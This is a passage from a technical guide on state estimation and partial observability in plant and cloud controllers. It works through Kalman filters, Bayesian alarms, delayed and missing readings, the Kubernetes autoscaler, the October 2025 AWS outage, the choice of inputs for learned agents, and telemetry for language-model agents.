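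A recurrent network keeps a list of internal numbers that it updates after every reading. It can in principle retain a fact for days, but its training determines what it actually retains, and a reviewer can't easily check this by reading the numbers. *RoboDreamer* (2026), on controlling humanoid robots, points out that a more capable memory architecture does not by itself teach a policy to reason about missing observations. In a hypothetical case from the survey by Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The robot then plans a path through the obstacle, and the delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop.

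A Kalman filter is a state estimator, a program that infers the state from readings over time and a model of the plant. It stores a best estimate and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For a reservoir level, each step has two parts:

predict: m ← m + u,  P ← P + Q

correct: K = P/(P + R),  m ← m + K(y − m),  P ← (1 − K)P

Here m is the estimated level, u is the rise the model predicts from the pumps, and y is the gauge reading. P is the variance of the estimate, Q is the variance that unmodelled changes add at each step, and R is the variance of the gauge's error. Suppose the model predicts 100 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a gauge with a standard deviation of 1 cm reads 103 cm. Then K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, the new estimate is 102.4 cm, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.9 cm. No other method does better on average if the plant is linear and the errors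 are independent, normally distributed and of known size. A gauge that always reads 3 cm high violates those assumptions, and the filter's estimates will become too high as well.

An explicit belief stores a probability for each possible state. It suits distinct conditions, such as a clear pipe and a blocked one, where an average of the two would be meaningless. It assumes that the list of states is complete and that the designer knows how often each state produces each reading. If the list is too long to store, a program can instead keep a few thousand sample states, called particles, and use the model to move each one forward in time.

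### Updating a belief

Suppose a pipe has a 1% chance of being blocked. An alarm detects 90% of blockages and also sounds for 5% of clear pipes. If it sounds, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a blockage:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009/0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The alarm is probably false, because clear pipes are much more common than blocked ones. The odds of a blockage start at 1 to 99, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18. A second alarm from a separate sensor raises the probability of a blockage to about 0.77.

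The right response depends on the costs. If clearing the pipe needlessly costs $20,000 and ignoring a blockage costs $100,000, the controller should act when the probability of a blockage exceeds about 0.17, using the threshold c/(c + L) from the pump example. It should therefore wait after one alarm and act after two.

A second message that only repeats the first reading would have arrived whether or not the pipe was blocked, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 0.15. A program that multiplied the odds by 18 for every message would exceed 99.99% after five copies of one faulty reading. Readings from two real sensors can also be partly redundant. If one percentage point of the 5% false alarm rate comes from a common-cause failure that sets off both sensors, two alarms give a probability of only about 0.41.

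The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but only if the sensor is working. If the second sensor is working and raises no alarm, that multiplies the odds of a blockage by 0.10/0.95 and lowers the probability from 0.15 to about 0.02. A disconnected sensor raises no alarm either, but that should leave the probability unchanged. A controller that can't distinguish "no alarm" from "no message" could therefore dismiss a real blockage because a cable has come loose.

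### How an estimator stays confidently wrong

In the Kalman equations, the variance P depends on Q and R but not on the reading y. The filter's confidence is therefore the same whether the readings are close to its predictions or far from them.

If the designer assumes a constant water level and sets both u and Q to zero, the filter roughly averages all its readings. If the level actually rises by 0.1 cm a minute, it has risen 10 cm after 100 minutes, but the estimate has risen only about 5 cm. With a gauge error of 1 cm, the filter's stated standard deviation is 0.1 cm, so the estimate is off by about 50 standard deviations. The error grows with more readings, because each new one counts for less than the one before.

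The designer can raise Q to keep the filter from ignoring new readings, but this makes the estimate noisier. The program should also monitor the differences between readings and predictions. These would average zero if the model were right, but in this example the readings are about 3 cm above the predictions after an hour.

A difference between a sensor's reading and a model's prediction can't show which of the two is wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes a learned agent that ignores sensors whose readings are surprising under its model. In simulated driving with up to five failed sensors, it kept more of its performance than the alternatives. In a plant, though, accurate readings from a burst pipe are also surprising. A controller that discards them will keep relying on its model when the model no longer applies, so a surprising reading should prompt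 a check against an independent instrument.

Limiting a reading's effect is less drastic than rejecting it. *From Data to Valves* (2026), on heating control, describes a forecaster with a fixed three-day memory and a proven bound on how far any single corrupt reading can move its output. The bound protects against an isolated spike, but a sensor that stays wrong for three days could fill the memory with bad readings.

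Beliefs have the same weakness when the designer has the alarm's error rates wrong. If the alarm really sounds for 25% of clear pipes, the probability of a blockage after two alarms is about 0.12, but the controller computes 0.77 and clears the pipe needlessly. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) examines how much error of this kind a finished policy can tolerate. In this small example, one line of algebra shows that acting after two alarms remains the better choice until the false-alarm rate passes about 20%. A designer who has measured that rate at between 3% and 8% therefore doesn't need to worry about this error.

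### When history does not help

History can't distinguish states that always give the same readings, as with the reservoir that has only an inflow meter. In other cases the evidence comes too late, as when a noisy gauge can't confirm the slow rise before the gate has to open. A restart can also erase the program's memory. Unless the program has saved its estimate and its uncertainty, it restarts with only a single reading and the designer's starting assumption.

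Using history can make decisions worse. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days, using a fixed rule that increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. Compared with the same rule given the true concentration, the rule chose differently in 2.59% of decisions when it used raw sensor readings and in 6.31% when it used the median of the last three. Readings came every 15 minutes, and during a steady rise the median of three readings is the middle one, so the rule was using a value 15 minutes older than the latest reading.

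The air hardly changed, with carbon dioxide above the limit 41.3% of the time with both raw and perfect readings, and 41.2% with the median. The wrong decisions had little effect because carbon dioxide builds up slowly, many of them fell close to the threshold, and missed and needless interventions roughly balanced. Saad Saoud did not calibrate the simulation to any real building and warns that a constant bias could do more harm than the random drift he tested. Wrong decisions would also do more harm in a machine that fails within one 15-minute step.

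### Readings that arrive late

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, defines an observation delay of τ as o(t) = s(t − τ), which means the controller receives the state as it was τ ago. Deciding on an action and executing it also take time. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total of the observation, decision and execution delays matters for choosing an action.

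For example, a level reading may be 60 seconds old, the controller may need 30 seconds to decide, and the pump may need 90 seconds to stop. If the water rises two inches a minute, it will be six inches above the reading by the time the pump stops. A language-model agent that spends several minutes studying metrics adds those minutes to the delay.

If the delay varies, readings can arrive out of order. Suppose a gauge measures 100 cm at 10:00 and 102 cm at 10:01, but the second message arrives first. A controller that sorts readings by arrival time will calculate that the water is falling.

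Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, explain why neither the latest reading nor a simple stack is enough. If each reading revealed the whole state, the controller could take the newest one and work forward through the commands sent since. When readings are partial, an older one that turns up late may contain something no later one does. Their agent therefore does the following:

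1. It stores each reading with the time of measurement.
2. It returns to the last moment before the first gap in the record.
3. From there, it steps forward to the present with a learned model, correcting the estimate wherever a reading exists and relying on the model's prediction wherever one is missing.
4. When a late reading arrives, it repeats the calculation with the gap filled.

The store never needs to go back further than the longest possible delay. In simulated control and robot tasks, this agent outperformed methods designed for fully observed problems. An agent trained on a wide range of delays also lost little performance when tested with longer ones. Karamzade and colleagues reject the common workaround of doing nothing until the data arrive, because a car that has detected an obstacle with one fast sensor can't wait for the slow ones.

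### Frozen values and false defaults

A frozen sensor keeps sending its last value, which looks fresh if the network gateway stamps each message on arrival. One test is whether the reading still varies. If one in five readings from a healthy gauge exactly matches the one before, ten matches in a row would happen by chance about once in ten million. The test fails for coarse gauges and for those that report only changes, because their readings often repeat in normal service. Those gauges need a heartbeat, a regular signal that the sensor is alive. Whatever the timestamp, a controller can also compare the reading with its commands, as the computer at Taum Sauk could have done with its pumps.

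When no value arrives, software often supplies one. A failed temperature query becomes 0 °C, a failed search for active alarms becomes an empty list, and a lost flow reading becomes the last known flow. Each of these is also a possible measurement, so the software has introduced state aliasing that the instruments didn't have. Filling in zeros is especially risky in learned controllers because engineers usually rescale each input to an average of 0, so a missing value replaced with 0 after rescaling looks like an average reading.

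In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) measured how much such faults harm learned estimators, which infer a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors. They used nine datasets, including a simulated chemical plant, battery charge and air quality, and applied ten kinds of fault to one sensor at a time. Sensors stuck at a fixed value did the most damage, raising the error by an average of 92% across the models. Every model became worse than guessing the training average under at least one fault. The model that was most accurate on clean data had the largest increase in error.

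Special training reduced the damage from faulty sensors, but all three methods tested made the estimates less accurate when the sensors were healthy. One method, input dropout, blanks out whole sensors at random during training. Used alone, it left the average error 48% higher under faults than on clean data. When a fault detector also flagged the bad sensor and the program replaced its reading with the training average, the increase was only 3.4%, the best result on all nine datasets. This assumes a detector that never errs and only one faulty sensor, but it is strong evidence for marking unreliable inputs before an estimator uses them.

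### What to send with each reading

Each value should carry the time of measurement, taken at the sensor, so that the controller can compute its age. The limit on age depends on how fast the quantity can change:

longest useful age = tolerable error / fastest change

A level reading that must be accurate to within three inches expires after 90 seconds if the level can rise two inches a minute. An outdoor temperature reading that must be accurate to within 1 °C expires after 15 minutes if the temperature changes by at most 4 °C an hour.

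Each value also needs a quality flag that separates good readings from suspect, substituted and failed ones. When there is no usable value, the controller should receive an explicit "unknown" that can't be used in calculations as a number. In Saad Saoud's simulation, missing values never turn into zeros. A learned policy needs the flag and the value's age as inputs, and it won't learn to use them unless they vary in its training examples.

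What the controller assumes about an unknown value should depend on the action it is considering:

| Missing reading | Action under consideration | Safer assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir level | Pump more water in | The reservoir is full |
| Reservoir level | Draw water out | The reservoir is at its minimum |
| Status of the standby pump | Stop the main pump | The standby will not start |
| Load on a server | Shut the server down | The server is busy |

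No single default for the reservoir level would be safe in both of the first two rows. With both assumptions in force, the plant neither fills nor drains, which is fine for a closed storage reservoir but dangerous for one on a river in flood. The designer then has to decide how long the plant can stay still and who takes over after that. (Some safety methods apply the same idea to beliefs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, have a vehicle act on the riskiest state that could have produced its reading.)

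### Missing metrics in the Kubernetes autoscaler

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on clusters of servers. Its autoscaler is a fixed-rule controller that, every 15 seconds by default, adjusts the number of pods, which are running copies of a program. The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the basic rule:

desired pods = current pods × current average / target average, rounded up

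The autoscaler takes no action if the ratio of the measured average to the target average is within 10% of 1. When some pods send no metrics, it first uses the others to work out whether to add or remove pods. It then recalculates the average, counting the pods without metrics as exactly at the target if it was going to remove pods, or as using nothing if it was going to add them.

Suppose there are ten pods with a target of 50% processor use, and four of them send no data:

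| | Six quiet pods | Six busy pods |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six | 20% | 80% |
| Result if the program ignored the gap | Cut to 4 pods | Grow to 16 pods |
| Value assumed for the missing four | 50% | 0% |
| Adjusted average | 32% | 48% |
| Actual result | Cut to 7 pods | No change |

If the program had counted missing values as zero in the first case, the average would have been 12% and the service would have shrunk to three pods.

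Kubernetes calls both assumptions conservative, and both do make changes smaller. But the second is conservative about adding capacity, which can leave the service overloaded. If the four pods stopped reporting because they were overloaded, the autoscaler does nothing when the service most needs more pods. Where overload is the greater danger, a designer should assume that silent pods are busy when deciding whether to add more.

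Two further rules favour keeping capacity. When the autoscaler uses several metrics and can't fetch one of them, it may still add pods but won't remove any. Before removing pods, it follows the highest of its recommendations from the last five minutes.

The status page can also mislead, because it shows the original average without the assumed values. In the second case, an operator or a language-model agent would see 80% against a target of 50%, but not the 48% that explains why no scaling is happening. The status is clearer when a metric is missing altogether. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot horizontal Pod autoscaling* lists the value "unknown" among the symptoms operators may see.

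### The AWS disruption of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted many of its services in Northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes conventional automation, with fixed checks, timers and failover rules, and mentions no learned policy or language model.

It began with DNS, the directory that translates a service's name into network addresses. For DynamoDB, a large database service, one program regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

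That night, unusual delays slowed one Enactor as it worked through its list. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest, then started a clean-up to delete plans that were far out of date. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when made but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and this emptied the directory entry at 23:48 Pacific time. No Enactor could repair the resulting state, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand, finishing by 02:25.

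A reading used to authorise an action must still be true when the action happens. Here, the controller should compare the plan's age with that of the current entry in the same step that writes the new one, so that nothing can change in between. It could also refuse to publish an empty list for a service that is supposed to be running. AWS disabled this automation worldwide and says it will fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before switching it back on.

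The database outage then left other programs without information. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes to keep a lease, a time-limited record that it is in charge of that server. Those checks needed DynamoDB. As leases expired, the servers were no longer candidates for new work, and some customers who tried to start virtual machines received "insufficient capacity" errors. The physical servers were still there, and virtual machines already running on them stayed healthy. Declining to use a server in an unknown condition may be sensible, but the error wrongly implied that there were too few servers, when the system was only missing information about them.

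The next failure came from health checks, which take a machine out of service if it doesn't respond. By early morning, AWS could start virtual machines again, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The health-check system for its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, brought new machines into service before those settings arrived. Checks then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Results flipped between failing and passing, so machines kept leaving the directory and returning.

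The flapping overloaded the health-check system, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which is meant to move traffic away from a failed data-centre zone. The failover removed working capacity, leaving some applications without enough. At 09:36, engineers switched off the automatic failover, the healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

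A failed health check shows only that a reply did not arrive. The target may be down, the network may be broken, or the checker may be at fault. When many targets fail together, a network or checker fault becomes much more likely, and removing all the targets is the wrong response to either. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover. With this limit, the program can avoid the worst result even if it misdiagnoses the fault.

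A smaller failure the same night shows why missing and invalid readings need separate flags. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass a subsystem holding account data if requests to it failed, but the subsystem returned invalid answers instead of failing. The site accepted them, and legitimate customers could not open or view support cases for almost three hours.

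### Training agents to cope with lost observations

Designers can train learned controllers on damaged readings before the controllers go into service. In *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference* (2022), Yang, Hung and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, collecting objects in a 3D world, and balancing a pole on a cart, once from measurements and once from images. They interfered with a set share of observations, from 0% to 50%, by replacing them with zeros, repeating the previous frame, adding random noise, or adding noise designed to mislead the network.

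During training, their agent also received a label showing which observations were damaged. It learned to predict the label and to switch between two sub-networks, one for clean observations and one for damaged ones. It received no labels during testing. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network, a network with a separate damage detector, two versions of a standard method for partially observed problems, and an agent that repeated its last good action whenever it detected damage. All had the same number of parameters, and they trained each agent 50 times.

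With 20% of observations blacked out or deliberately distorted, the new agent did best in all four tasks, and the ordinary network did poorly. Repeating the last good action worked well in some tasks and badly in others. In the pole-balancing task with measurements, at 20% random noise, the new agent chose the same action as it would have from the clean observation 98.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary network. With misleading noise, the figures were 98.5% and 9.7%.

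The protection didn't transfer well between kinds of damage. In a version of the pole task where 195 counts as success, an agent trained on random noise alone scored 195 on random noise but 154 on misleading noise. An agent trained on both scored 195 on each. Plants also tend to lose data in long stretches, while the main experiments damaged each observation independently. If each reading has a 20% chance of being lost, the chance of losing ten in a row from any given step is about one in ten million. Yang and colleagues tested varying interference separately, but *MEMBOT* (2025), a later method that trains a memory for lost observations separately from the policy, notes that most earlier work did not model persistent outages.

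Some newer experiments do remove observations for several steps in a row. *CroSTAta* (2025) trained a robot-arm policy with gaps in its camera images. On a block-stacking task with images missing, the policy succeeded in 52.3% of trials, compared with 42.3% and 37.7% for two other methods. Training with gaps also raised success when every image was available, from 64.7% to 71.3%, whereas the special training that Brandt and colleagues tested reduced performance on clean data. This improvement was on one task, though, and missing images still caused a large drop in success, from 71.3% to 52.3%.

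*Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) compares two responses to lost observations in ten simulated robot tasks. Some policies held the arm still until data returned, while the new policy continued the movement it had already planned. The new policy remained robust as the chance of losing each observation rose from 35% to 70%. Continuing makes sense when an arm is halfway through a movement and the scene isn't changing. But if a pump is filling a reservoir without a working level gauge, repeating the last action or following the existing plan would keep the water rising.

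## Decide which inputs a learning agent should receive

Most of the remedies so far add inputs. If a controller with 50 readings also receives the age and quality flag of each, it has 150 inputs, and including twelve steps of history raises that to 1,800. A designer could even pass on everything the plant records and leave the training to find what matters. This would remove every confusion the instruments can remove, but it would also slow down learning, introduce correlations that break once the agent takes control, and add readings that can fail.

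### What an extra input costs

Suppose each reading has ten levels, and a learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of readings. Two readings need 100 entries, and five need 100,000. Luo and colleagues had 300 samples a day from their cooling plants. At that rate, visiting every entry in the larger table once would take at least 333 days. Neural networks need less data because they generalise between similar readings, but they still have to learn which inputs to ignore.

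A recent heating study shows how extra information can hurt for this reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simulated five-room house for 100 heating seasons. They ran one algorithm with and without a recurrent memory of earlier readings. When the agent set only the water temperature, the two versions did equally well, with rooms outside the comfort band by an average of 0.34 °C without memory and 0.35 °C with it. When the agent also controlled the valve for each room, the averages were 0.47 °C without memory and 0.91 °C with it. An agent with memory could ignore it, so its best possible policy is at least as good, but training didn't find that policy.

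Extra inputs also make it more likely that one will match the failures by chance, especially when failures are rare. If a plant has records of four failures and four healthy runs, an irrelevant on/off signal that is equally likely to be on or off has a 1 in 256 chance of being on in every failure and off in every healthy run. Luo and colleagues had 176 measurements available. With that many such signals, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 50%.

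Each added input also raises the chance that at least one is missing. If each input is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, an agent with 12 inputs lacks at least one of them 1.2% of the time. With 95 inputs, that rises to about 9%, and the policy needs a safe response to each gap.

### Experiments that add inputs

Two older studies of simulated buildings measured the effect of the input set directly. Wang, Willes and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control*, used a warehouse with three zones in a hot desert climate. The agent chose among ten combinations of heating and cooling setpoints. The researchers sorted the 19 available variables into four groups and added the groups one after another, training for 50 episodes each time and testing on weather the agent had not met. These are the results for a deep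 Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network:

| Inputs | Energy (kWh) | Time outside 18–27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and humidity | 26,906 | 6.07% |
| Plus energy use | 26,080 | 8.62% |
| Plus current setpoints | 25,879 | 11.00% |
| Plus the rest, such as occupancy | 25,639 | 10.85% |

Energy use fell by about 5% overall, while temperature violations rose by more than 75%. An older method that stores its values in a table ran out of memory after two groups. Adding the energy group raised its violations from 36.19% to 39.64% without saving any energy.

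Wang and colleagues think this happened because such simple learners received too many inputs. A separate test in the same paper suggests that the extra inputs did more than move the agent along the usual trade-off between energy and comfort. With all the inputs and less weight on energy in the reward, the agent used 26,222 kWh and was out of range 8.99% of the time. The agent with only the first two groups did slightly better on both measures. But the paper gives one figure per setting and no spread between training runs, so a gap this small may be chance. The groups were also always added in the same order, so the results don't show what effect occupancy, for example, would have had on its own.

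In *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Kathirgamanathan, Mangina and Finn (2021) compared three sets of inputs for an agent that set the cooling temperature in a simulated twelve-storey office in Rome. They trained the agent on April to June and tested it on one working week in July.

| Inputs | Electricity cost | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Small: price, power use, room temperature, time, weather | €5,201 | 0.66 |
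| Medium: also storage temperature, occupancy, the past hour's readings, coming prices | €5,150 | 0.14 |
| Large: also weather forecasts | €5,096 | 2.08 |

The fixed rules cost €5,702, with 0.60 degree-hours of discomfort. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recommend the medium set, but the case for it is weaker than it looks in the table, because one room that is two degrees too warm for an hour would produce about 2.08 degree-hours, and all three agents ended training with nearly the same reward. The researchers also used the same July week to choose the learning settings. The large set had perfect forecasts, so it might do worse with real ones.

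Neither result shows that a particular number of inputs is right. A different building, a larger network or a longer training run could reverse the ranking. Experiments of this kind are also biased against inputs meant to reveal breakdowns. The simulated sensors didn't drift or freeze, and the equipment didn't break down, so those inputs could add complexity but no benefit.

Newer studies mostly choose one input set rather than compare several. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) does test enlarging the observation from 53 to 61 values, but the added values come from re-expressing information as waves of several frequencies, not from new sensors, and each episode covers one mild summer day. The input sets differ widely between studies. The cooling agent in *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a data-centre benchmark, receives six values: two that encode the hour, the outdoor temperature, the processor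 and graphics loads, and its own previous setpoint. None of these is a temperature inside the building, so a failed fan would leave all six unchanged. *One Agent per Zone* (2026) gives the agents in its simulated office 95 values, including every zone's temperature and readings from an electricity meter added for each floor. Without those meters, the agents could not tell from the building's total which floor was using the power.

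### When the agent mistakes an effect for a cause

Some agents learn by imitation, predicting what a human expert did in each recorded situation rather than trying actions and collecting rewards. An extra input can make such an agent score better in every test on the records but fail as soon as it takes control.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain this with a car. The agent learns from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the agent learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the agent brakes, so it never starts braking. An agent trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to look at the pedestrian, and it drives well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable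 and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes another name for this, the latching problem, because the agent latches on to traces of earlier actions.

Plant records can lead to the same mistake. Suppose an operator opens a relief valve once a day for an hour, and the plant logs its position every minute. The valve changes position twice in 1,440 records. A program that repeats the last position will match the operator 99.9% of the time, but it will never open a valve that starts closed.

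De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. In the Atari games, they showed the action as a small symbol on the screen. The agents that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the agents that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the agent with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on recordings held back from training but scored lower when it played.

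They also report results from another group's study of driving in a realistic video game. The agent that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than the one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Past positions are useful to a driver. The fault was in imitation training, which had no way to separate their proper use from copying.

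De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it can act on any subset. Then they run it with different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. After tens of trial runs in the two simpler tasks, the network performed nearly as well as agents that had never received the misleading input. If trial runs are too dangerous, the designer can ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Asking the expert worked in the simpler tasks but not in the Atari games.

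A later remedy is to train the network to attend to the parts of the screen where human players looked. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) did this with past actions printed on the screen and raised performance by 571% over plain imitation. In a control room, engineers could ask operators which displays they used for each decision. This is cheaper than tracking their gaze, but none of these studies tested it.

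All these methods need the true cause to be among the inputs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that practical remedies generally assume this. If the operator opened the valve because he heard the pump rattle, and the plant has no microphone, hiding the valve position leaves the agent with nothing to act on.

Agents that learn by trial and error run less risk of this confusion because they experience the results of their own actions. A previous setpoint is therefore a reasonable input for the agent in DCcluster-Opt, which learns in simulation. But the confusion can return through the reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers found it in three robot tasks where a program learned the reward from people's choices between pairs of runs, and that it persisted even with large numbers of choices.

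### Inputs that exist only in the simulator

A simulator can supply the exact heat in a tank or tomorrow's demand for steam. A policy that learns to depend on either value can't run on a site that lacks that value.

Lademann and colleagues' research factory in Darmstadt measures tank temperatures and the heat, electricity and gas flows of every boiler, generator and consumer, which is more than a typical factory measures. At industrial sites, demand forecasts depend on production plans and may be uncertain or missing. The agent deployed in Darmstadt therefore used a deliberately modest set of inputs: the tank temperatures, the total heat demand, the state of each machine, how long the generators had been running, the factory's operating mode, its other electricity use and current energy prices. It did not receive forecasts or the machines' heat output and energy use, although the factory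 could have supplied the latter two.

In simulation, operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour with the agent and 8.8 with the fixed rules. Over three days on the real network, they were 8.6 cents with the agent and 8.3 with the rules. Both in simulation and on the real network, the agent kept switching the storage between charging and discharging, left one of the two generators off and made no use of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing forecasts and partly to the weights in the reward and the discount on later rewards. But missing forecasts alone can't explain why the advantage disappeared, because the agent lacked them in simulation too. The simulation is a more likely cause. When the researchers fitted it to real data, several settings reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements.

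An input can also exist in both the simulation and the real building but have different effects in each. Manjavacas and colleagues trained their agent entirely in simulation, then ran it in an occupied house in Madrid in March and April 2026. It generally kept the rooms comfortable, but some became too warm even with their heating valves fully closed. The researchers attributed this to sunshine, whose effect the simulation had not reproduced accurately. If an agent had learned from that simulation how much sunlight heats a room, its estimate would have been wrong for the real house.

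### Letting only the critic see everything

Information available only in a simulator can still help during training. Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the value of actions, and shift the actor towards actions with above-average estimates. Only the actor is deployed, so the critic can use any data from the simulator.

In the analysis by Lambrechts and colleagues, a critic that receives the true state avoids the aliasing bias of the Tiger example, so the actor learns from better estimates. The best policy available to the actor stays the same, but training finds it more quickly and reliably. The drawback is that the actor has to fit values that depend on things it can't observe, which can be less accurate than with an ordinary critic. Lambrechts and colleagues note that several well-known successes used such critics, including the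 magnetic control of plasma in a fusion device.

It may seem simpler to train a teacher that sees everything and have the real controller imitate it. The pump example, in which the best policy loses $10,000 per decision on average, shows why this can fail. Suppose a $500 vibration test would reveal the pump's condition. A teacher that already knows the condition never orders the test, so a controller that copies it never learns to. Testing every time would have cut the loss to $500. (Later methods adjust the teacher so that copying it gives the best policy for the student.)

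A critic that receives only the true state has a related defect. The failing pump is in the same state before and after the test, so the critic gives both moments the same value, although the actor will respond correctly only after the test. Giving the critic the actor's memory as well as the true state fixes this.

If the plant has no vibration test, the actor still can't tell the two pumps apart in service, whatever information the critic received in training. If a full-state critic works much better than the finished controller, that is a reason to look for another sensor.

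### What a learned compression throws away

Designers who want to use many readings but give the agent few inputs often train a network to compress the readings. They usually train it to reconstruct the original readings with the smallest average squared error, and a rare signal contributes very little to that average.

Take a leak flag that is 1 in one record out of 1,000 and otherwise 0. If the compression drops the flag and always reconstructs its mean, the average squared error is

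p(1 − p) = 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to a reading's variance. Reproducing that noise therefore reduces the compression's error ten times as much as keeping the leak flag does. Rescaling every input to the same variance corrects this, because the flag then jumps to about 32 when the leak occurs. But if the training records contain no leak, the flag never changes and rescaling can't help.

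A compression trained to predict reward can instead discard early signs of a costly failure. If the weight of a reward falls by 1% with each five-minute step of delay, a failure that costs $2 million a week from now, 2,016 steps away, counts for about a third of a cent. A vibration pattern that predicts the failure would therefore add almost nothing to the accuracy of the reward prediction.

Compressing images can reduce an agent's reward even when the reconstructions look good. De Haan and colleagues compressed each Atari image to 30 or 50 numbers, choosing the smallest size whose reconstructions looked good to them, and the agents still lost some reward.

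The survey of world models by Wang and colleagues lists three kinds of evidence that a compressed internal state has kept the information that matters. A probe is a small classifier used to detect a given fact, such as a leak, from that state. Hazard recall is the share of real hazards that the state still represents. An intervention changes the fact and measures the effect on the decision. Designers need interventions because a probe can succeed even when the policy doesn't use the information. The survey also proposes counting a model's error as critical only if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which of two plans ranks as safer. That is a better measure than average reconstruction error, but it can find only the hazards that the tests include. It is simplest to send the few signals that separate critical states directly to the policy, without compression.

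### How to add, remove and justify an input

An input needs a reason before it needs an experiment. For each candidate, the designer can work through these steps:

1. Name the decision it would change. It may separate a pair in the table of critical states, or it may affect cost, as an electricity price does. An average of several readings needs the same justification as a single one.
2. Check that the site has it, at the required speed and accuracy. If only the simulator has it, give it to the critic or budget for a sensor.
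3. Ask whether an earlier action produces it. If the agent learns by imitation, train with and without it and compare the two in control, not on recordings.
4. Train several agents with and several without it, using different random starts and tuning both groups equally. Test them on weeks that played no part in the tuning, and report the critical cases separately from the averages.
5. Freeze, blank and bias the input in simulation. If the policy then acts dangerously, the input needs a backup or a safe response to its loss.
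6. Record the reason, the source, the permitted range and age, and the response when it is missing. Store the scaling with the policy, as DCcluster-Opt does, so that the numbers have the same meaning in service as in training.

For the Darmstadt network, these steps might give the following decisions:

| Candidate input | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generator running time | Keep | The generators should run for at least three hours on average |
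| Heat flow into and out of the tank | Add and test | May separate a full tank from an empty one |
| Exact heat in the tank, from the simulator | Critic only | The site can't measure it |
| Demand forecast | Test with realistic errors | Could help the agent use cheap electricity, but may be wrong |
| Operator's previous command | Leave out when imitating | The agent may copy it |

Removing inputs needs more care than adding them. If two thermometers carry the same information, removing either one does no harm, so a designer who tests them separately might remove both. Designers should therefore remove one input at a time and retest after each removal. They should also keep any input that alone separates a critical pair, even if removing it doesn't affect energy or comfort, because ordinary operation may never produce the case where it matters.

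## Prepare telemetry for a language-model agent

The designer of a learned policy fixes its inputs before training, but a language-model agent chooses many of its own inputs while it works. It queries tools that read the system's telemetry: metrics (numbers measured at intervals), logs (records of events), traces (records of a request's path between programs) and alerts. Each tool returns text, a table or a summary. This reply goes into the agent's context, the text the model can read when it decides what to do next. Context space is limited, so the software around the model often shortens or drops older replies.

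### The agent's questions shape what it observes

For this kind of controller, the observation y depends on the query q as well as the state x:

y = h(x, q)

A language-model agent chooses each query based on earlier replies. It can confuse two system states if it never makes the query that would distinguish them, even when the telemetry contains the necessary data. Suppose an agent asks for the average error rate of ten equally busy servers and receives 2%. All ten may be failing on 2% of requests, or one may be failing on 20% and the others on none. Querying each server's error rate would show which is true.

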